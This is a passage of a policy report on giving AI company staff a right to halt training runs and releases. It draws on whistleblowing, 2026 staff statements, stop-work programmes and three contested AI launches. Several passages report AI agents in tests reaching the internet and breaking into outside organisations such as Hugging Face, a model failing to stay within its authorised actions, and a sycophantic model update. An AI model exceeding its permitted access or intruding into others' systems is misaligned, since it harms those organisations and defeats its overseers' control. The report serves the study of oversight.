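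If she can only warn, she has to decide by Thursday how much to reveal. People could use a detailed warning to remove the safeguards as soon as they download the model. The company could easily deny a vague one, and a careful journalist might need more than two days to confirm it. Bad publicity could still persuade executives to wait. But US officials, who had far more influence than one engineer, asked Anthropic in June to pause the release of Fable 5, without success.

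An employee who can both halt an upload and warn people outside the company can halt it first and tell nobody outside while her colleagues check the result that prompted the halt. If the board votes to publish anyway, she can take the evidence to a regulator and the company's embedded evaluator. They may persuade the board to reconsider, and if they don't, her warning may at least give the authorities time to prepare.

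If the board votes to override a halt and the company uploads the files five minutes later, a public warning comes too late. A company that overrides a halt on an irreversible step should therefore wait at least two more days before acting.

### Why each power needs the other

Executives are less likely to override a halt if they expect the public to find out. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $50 million by keeping a release on hold for five more days. Suppose also that news of executives overriding a safety halt would lower its market value by 1%, or $15 billion. Executives who cared only about market value would then leave the halt in place if they saw more than a 1 in 300 chance of the news getting out.

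The 1% is a guess, and investors might not react at all. A bigger problem is that an engineer who told her managers to keep the halt or read about it in the newspapers could force them to keep even a halt that the evidence did not support. She would also look like a blackmailer. A standing rule that anyone involved in a halt may report an override to named outside bodies would be better. Executives would then know that an override could be reported, without anyone having to threaten them.

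A halt also makes a later warning more accurate. Suppose only 1 in 50 early alarms is correct, roughly as in the earlier example of a monitor. If staff published every alarm, 49 of every 50 warnings would be false and people would soon ignore them. Suppose staff instead halt the work and run a check that exposes nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real one. About six of the 50 alarms would remain, each with a 17% chance of being correct. A second independent check of the same quality would raise that chance to 67%. Real checks would miss some hazards, but even a day of testing could make a warning credible enough to deserve attention.

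An engineer who cannot halt the work has to choose between warning the public too early and investigating while the danger continues. This choice is hardest when the hazard develops quickly.

### Where the two powers conflict

A person who has called a halt may have seen logs, code and descriptions of unreleased training methods. Publishing them could help a rival copy the methods or show criminals how to get past a safeguard, but a useful warning can leave them out. She could disclose that staff halted a release over a biological hazard, that the board overrode the halt, and which directors voted for the override. Outsiders could not verify the hazard from that statement, but an embedded evaluator could confirm the halt and the override.

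A company might also use an internal right to halt to keep staff quiet. It could argue that the right is the "adequate process" in the letter's fourth principle, and that anyone who goes to the press has betrayed a system set up to address their concerns. When staff asked for new channels in 2024, OpenAI replied by citing the ones it already had. Employment contracts should state that staff need not call a halt before reporting a hazard to the authorities. They should also define when the internal process has failed, for example when executives override a halt without testing the repair, or miss the deadline for a written answer.

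Calling a halt makes it much harder to warn the public anonymously afterwards. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post that draws on advice from people who help whistleblowers, calls it a classic mistake to complain internally and then leak, because the company can easily guess that the same person did both. It adds that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. Someone who has stopped a training run would be an even more obvious suspect than someone who has sent a complaint.

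Speaking as a group offers some protection. Psst, a non-profit that gives legal help to tech workers, matches people with similar concerns so they can come forward together, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Colleagues who reviewed a halt could join the person who called it in warning the public, which would make it harder for the company to identify who spoke first. But this takes time, and it provides little anonymity if only three people saw the evidence.

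The most serious conflict between halting and warning is over access to information. After an embarrassing disclosure, managers may let fewer people see test results, and then fewer people can call a halt. If 20 engineers can see a worrying result and each independently has a 10% chance of halting the work, the chance of a halt is about 88%. If managers respond to a leak by limiting access to five engineers, it falls to about 41%. Engineers do not act independently, so these figures exaggerate the effect of limiting access.

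There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic had reasons besides leaks, such as its growth, for sending its complete risk reports to fewer people. A company can reduce the conflict by ensuring that employees worried about a hazard get a prompt answer, internally or from an evaluator, so that they have less reason to go public. It could also promise that everyone who works on a model will keep access to that model's safety results, and let the evaluator check that it does so.

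### What staff achieved by speaking out in 2026

AI company staff spoke out far more in 2026 than in 2024. They won endorsements, promises and political attention, but none of these public warnings appears to have directly stopped a training run or a release.

The largest effort was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers eventually signed it. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of that research.

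The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but did not want one. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues that this helped so many people sign, because they did not have to agree on whether it was time to slow down.

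The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so, unlike with the 2024 letter, employees did not have to defy their leaders to sign. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The endorsements made a coordinated slowdown easier to discuss, but they gave an engineer who found a hazard no new power to stop it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

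Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew much more public attention. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to Fortune, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

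Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon probably contributed to these responses, but he was not the only cause. The Irish Times reported that the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed researchers at several companies, and Altman had suggested in July that the industry might have to slow down.

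David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that the company had thrived on trial and error but that this approach was no longer safe enough. He urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company does not appear to have changed any policy because of the essay.

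Resigning to warn the public makes the warning more credible, because the person has given up a valuable job. But it also ends their access to the company's systems, so they can no longer notice a new hazard or halt anything. If the most worried people are the first to leave, the company loses those most likely to use a right to halt.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to give such people a reason to stay. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition supports interested employees and is exploring other ways of organising, but does not seem to have won a public concession from any developer yet.

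Staff pressure has changed company decisions before. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google eventually said it would not renew the contract. The campaign succeeded, but declining to renew a contract is far slower than a halt.

Later in the autumn of 2026, critics attacked Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill it had circulated privately. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the draft would have let the federal government halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a particular federal court that there was an imminent risk, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, but Wiblin saw no sign that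 the new version would let states halt training or deployment themselves. He wants staff to keep up the pressure.

An organised group could also refuse to work. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled researchers are so hard to replace that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. Staff who strike over a danger that affects only the public may lose that protection, but the post suggests that some safety demands, such as better staffing of safety teams, also concern working conditions.

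A large enough strike could stop a project that one employee's refusal could not. But organisers would need days or weeks to agree on demands and recruit colleagues, and an AI agent that had broken into another company's servers would have finished long before then. Threatening to strike would be more useful for getting a right to halt into everyone's contract.

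## Would anyone use the right?

Some staff would probably use the right, but nobody can say how many. As of October 2026, no AI developer was known to have tested an employee right to halt, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from workplaces where people can already stop the work, and from AI projects that went ahead even though some staff had doubts.

### How often workers stop a job

Workers often stop jobs when stopping is an ordinary part of the work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study in which Havinga rode along with six repair crews at a water utility. On more than half the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed all or part of nearly half their jobs to another crew.

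The crews stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, because a shift was about to end, or because a repair would have cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't think of these as safety decisions. The dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, and crews did not have to convince anyone that stopping was right.

Most of these stops would not count as halts at an AI company, because Havinga and colleagues included every job that a crew considered leaving unfinished, for any reason. Their sample of ten operators at one utility also can't be used to estimate a rate elsewhere. Their findings on safety checklists are more useful. Crews had to complete a checklist before each hazardous job, but Havinga saw only one stop he could link to a checklist, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer. All but one of the crews said their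 checklists contained steps that were impossible to follow. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have had the same tools and the same problem.

An engineer might reason the same way. If every team at her company tests agents without the monitoring the rules require, halting one test will seem pointless. She is more likely to halt it if she has a better way to run it, such as on machines without internet access.

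Stopping is harder when it means confronting someone. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping work depends on more than the individual's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues, the focus groups in that study mentioned fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk, and job security. A formal stop-work policy helped because workers could give it as their reason for stopping.

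The law firm Fisher Phillips cites an unnamed survey of construction employees. Half had seen an injury or death caused by one of five avoidable behaviours at work, but only 25% said they would confront a co-worker acting unsafely or speak up about a hazard. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, and speaking up is easier than stopping a job. Still, the figure suggests that the 20% chance of a halt in the earlier examples is not absurdly low.

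### A hospital that counts its alerts

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, has one of the best-documented programmes for halting unsafe work outside heavy industry. Its executives started the programme in autumn 2002, after seeing Toyota workers stop a production line. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), staff must halt any activity that could cause a patient further harm and report it by phone or online. A safety specialist is on call at all hours.

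In a 2002 survey, most of the hospital's employees believed they would be punished or lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes, according to Transforming Health Care's *Safety Crusade*. By the start of 2004, an estimated third of employees had raised an alert, and the number of alerts then grew for a decade. The yearly averages in this table are rough because they come from running totals in *Safety Crusade* and in Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*.

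| Period | Alerts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 to about 2010 | More than 15,000 | About 2,000 |
| About 2010 to September 2014 | About 35,000 | About 9,000 |
| End of 2014 | 879, apparently per month | About 10,500 |

Among about 5,000 staff, 10,500 alerts a year is roughly two per person, but few of them resemble a halt. In the earlier years only about 1% were "red", the category for anything life-threatening or seriously harmful. The least serious alerts could concern an out-of-date tuna sandwich or a faulty lift. If 1% were still red in 2014, that would be about 105 red alerts that year, or one for every 48 employees. Some red alerts came after the patient had already been hurt.

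Part of the growth came from a change of definition. At first an alert had to concern a "significant" event, and staff and executives delayed repairs by arguing at length about what was significant. The hospital dropped the requirement in February 2005. Staff also saw that alerts got results. In the programme's early years, a nurse refused to start a patient's chemotherapy without two required tests. She reported the doctor, who berated her for it, and the hospital suspended him and thanked her. Transforming Health Care says the story spread quickly through the hospital.

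But people can know about a right to stop, and see colleagues use it, without using it themselves. In November 2004, a technician at Virginia Mason filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of the dye that makes blood vessels visible on a scan. Both were clear liquids in steel bowls on the same table. The radiologist injected the antiseptic into Mary McClinton, who died 19 days later. The hospital later learned that some people had come into the room before the procedure, looked at the table and wondered whether it was safe. None of them said anything, although informal surveys had found by the start of that year that every employee knew about the alerts.

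The people who looked at that table are probably the best guide to how an uneasy but unsure AI engineer would behave. In 2013, after a decade of alerts, 80% of respondents to the hospital's own survey said that staff spoke up freely about threats to patients. That is a good result by the standards of 2002, but one in five respondents did not say so.

### Three AI launches that went ahead

In three well-known cases, AI company staff had doubts about a launch or test that went ahead, and none of them had a right to halt it.

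In early 2023 Google was hurrying to release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. Bloomberg, which interviewed 18 current and former employees and reviewed internal documents, reported that one tester thought Bard's advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Another employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended blocking the release, and that their director removed the recommendation and played down the risks. The director said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks the reviewers had missed. She said reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

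Many people at Google knew about the problem, so a right to halt would have given the reviewers a delay and an answer to their objections. It probably would not have cancelled the launch, because executives believed that warnings and a limited release were enough. The reporting is strong evidence that staff objected, since it draws on documents as well as interviews, but weaker evidence of how much the director changed, because the two sides disagree about that.

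In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the required prior approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and then confirmed it, which makes this the best established of the three cases. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

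The employee in the hallway knew of the breach and was willing to report it. But a right to halt work at OpenAI would not have covered a test Microsoft was running, unless the contract between the companies extended the right to such tests. A Microsoft employee with the right could have used it easily, because she would have had to show only that the approval was missing, not argue about what GPT-4 might do. Software that blocked new models from running without a recorded approval would have been even better, because no employee would have needed the courage to step in.

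OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that safety staff had felt pressed to finish their tests in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee said they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated its persuasiveness "medium", the highest rating that permitted release under its rules.

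A right to halt would have helped most in this case. The testers knew they were short of time, the launch date was set, and one of them could have used the right to delay the release until the tests were finished. But given OpenAI's published rating, the company would then have released the same model a week or two later. The evidence for the time pressure is fairly good, because a company representative also acknowledged it. The claim about persuasion depends on anonymous sources and is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI published.

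(The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 was a separate launch, and the testers' doubts about it were much vaguer.)

Someone spoke up in each of the three cases, which suggests that some AI staff would use a right to halt if they had one. But journalists seldom hear about launches where everyone with doubts kept quiet, so these cases cannot show how often people speak up.

Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google DeepMind's UK staff voted in 2026 to unionise, mainly over military uses of the company's AI. They want an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google does not meet their demands, they are considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Google's main products but keep making minor updates so that nobody noticed. Lovely, who supports the campaign, sees it as a sign that AI workers are discovering their power.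 It also suggests that some of them would rather resist without managers noticing, which they could not do by calling a halt.

### Hazards that nobody recognised

A right to halt cannot help people who don't know that they are looking at a hazard. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 developed over about two months:

- **May:** OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised network traffic but did not grasp what it meant.
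- **11 to 13 July:** Agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which stopped them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **20 July:** OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An audit that month also explained the traffic in May.

Nobody would have had a reason to call a halt in May unless a rule required stopping a run after any unexplained outside connection.

Anthropic's staff had missed similar incidents. As *Who Can Say No?* recounts, the company searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Staff had not called a halt because they had not checked the records for such incidents.

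The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack are a partial exception. They had seen that the company might not notice an attack. If they had been able to halt the tests until monitoring improved, OpenAI might have understood the traffic in May. This is the most plausible way that a right to halt could have changed what happened in July, but only if the right covered missing safeguards as well as visible dangers.

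### When managers stop a release themselves

Managers sometimes put other concerns ahead of the schedule and stop a release without being forced to. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a product so close to launch is a bigger sacrifice than most of that year's pauses in training.

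The decision still does not show that a right to halt is unnecessary. It came two months after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while politicians and its own staff were watching the company closely. OpenAI could also sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The tests had produced a result that executives could see for themselves, unlike the impressions of a few worried testers. Executives might decide differently with less scrutiny, no other new model to sell and weaker evidence. However, managers may stop more releases than outsiders realise, because a company has little reason to announce a product it has dropped.

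A right to halt is worth more when managers stop fewer hazardous runs and releases on their own. Suppose 100 training runs and releases have a serious hazard, and managers stop 60 of them unprompted. If staff recognise the hazard in half of the other 40 and call a halt in a quarter of those, they stop five more. If managers had stopped only 20, staff would stop ten of the remaining 80 at the same rates. Nobody knows the real figures. In either case, doubling the share of hazards that staff recognise would help as much as doubling their willingness to act, so better monitoring could be as valuable as better protection against retaliation.

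### Four things to ask of a company

A company could announce a right to halt that its staff never dare to use. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a test for any claim about who can stop an AI system. The claim must include an identifiable person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. The paper treats an untested power to stop as "a claim, not a fact", and a company that has never used or tested its stop should say so.

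The test needs a small change when hundreds of employees hold the right. There is no single holder to name, but the company can name the duty officer who must carry out every halt and the people who review it. A good answer might read: "Any engineer with access to a model may halt its training. The duty officer this week is Maria Lopez. The rule took effect on 1 March. Staff have called seven halts since then, and METR watched us rehearse two more."

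OpenAI's Preparedness Framework passes part of the test because it has a date and an identifiable person who makes the final decision. The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI's executives can stop its work, but not that an engineer could.

### Why a count of halts is not a score

A company that reports no halts in a year may have had no hazards, or its staff may have missed them or been afraid to act. Twenty halts could mean that the work is dangerous, that staff trust the system, or that one test keeps giving false alarms. At Virginia Mason, alerts rose partly because the hospital had changed what counted as one, and at Ford, mistrust may have kept cord pulls low.

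The important measure is the share of hazards that led to a halt. Suppose two companies each report four justified halts, but the first had five serious hazards and the second had forty. The first halted for 80% of its hazards and the second for 10%. The published counts don't show this difference, and neither company knows how many hazards it missed.

Making the count a target would make it a worse measure. Virginia Mason aimed for 1,000 alerts a month, which is reasonable when most alerts report small problems. At an AI company, a target for halts would encourage needless ones, and rewarding managers for having few halts would encourage them to pressure staff not to call them.

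*Who Can Say No?* argues that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before any stop was necessary. This measure gives credit to a manager who postpones a release because an engineer is worried about it. Managers could still inflate it by recording trivial changes, so a company should publish it alongside the number of halts called, how long each took to take effect, how many halts executives overrode, and how many callers were still at the company a year later. Engineers deciding whether to call a halt would probably look first at how many previous callers had stayed.

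### Drills and planted faults

Drills can show whether a halt would work. An engineer calls the duty officer at an unannounced time and asks for a halt. An observer records how long it takes to stop the run, save a checkpoint, switch off automatic restarts and cut off any agents. The company could hold most drills while a run is already down because of an ordinary fault, and lose only a few extra minutes of training.

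The company should also rehearse an unauthorized restart, in which a manager tries to resume the run without the second signature and the observer checks whether the software allows it. If it does, anyone under deadline pressure could undo a real halt the same way.

These drills test whether the halt process works, but not whether an engineer would call a halt. To test that, the company can plant false signs of danger and see how people respond. Airport security software does this by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener whether she spotted it. An AI company could add a false record of an agent connecting to an outside server, or raise a test score above the limit at which work should stop. Because the company knows how many false signs it planted, it can calculate the share that led to a halt, which it could not do by only counting halts.

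The company should then ask the people who did nothing whether they noticed the planted fault. If it plants ten faults and staff notice four and call a halt over three, the problem is that staff miss too many faults, and stronger employment contracts would barely help. If staff notice nine but call a halt over only three, they are probably afraid or think that halting is pointless.

Planting ten faults gives only a rough estimate of how often staff would halt the work. If they halt it in six cases out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. With 30 halts out of 50, the range narrows to 45% to 74%. A single company may need several years to plant 50 faults without its staff coming to expect them, so developers could pool their results through an outside evaluator.

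Planted faults can also do damage. Staff who know that some alarms are false may dismiss a real attack as an exercise. The company should tell everyone to treat every alarm as real, and give an embedded evaluator a sealed list of the planted faults so that reviewers can identify an exercise within minutes of the halt. It should keep the results out of performance reviews, because the purpose is to test the company rather than individual employees. An engineer punished for missing a planted fault would halt everything for a while and distrust whoever planted it.

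No exercise fully reproduces the pressure of a real halt. Stopping a run during a quiet week is much easier than stopping a release the night before launch, after hundreds of colleagues have worked on it for months. The company should therefore plant some of the faults in the last days before a release and, if someone calls a halt, let the halt delay the launch for an hour.
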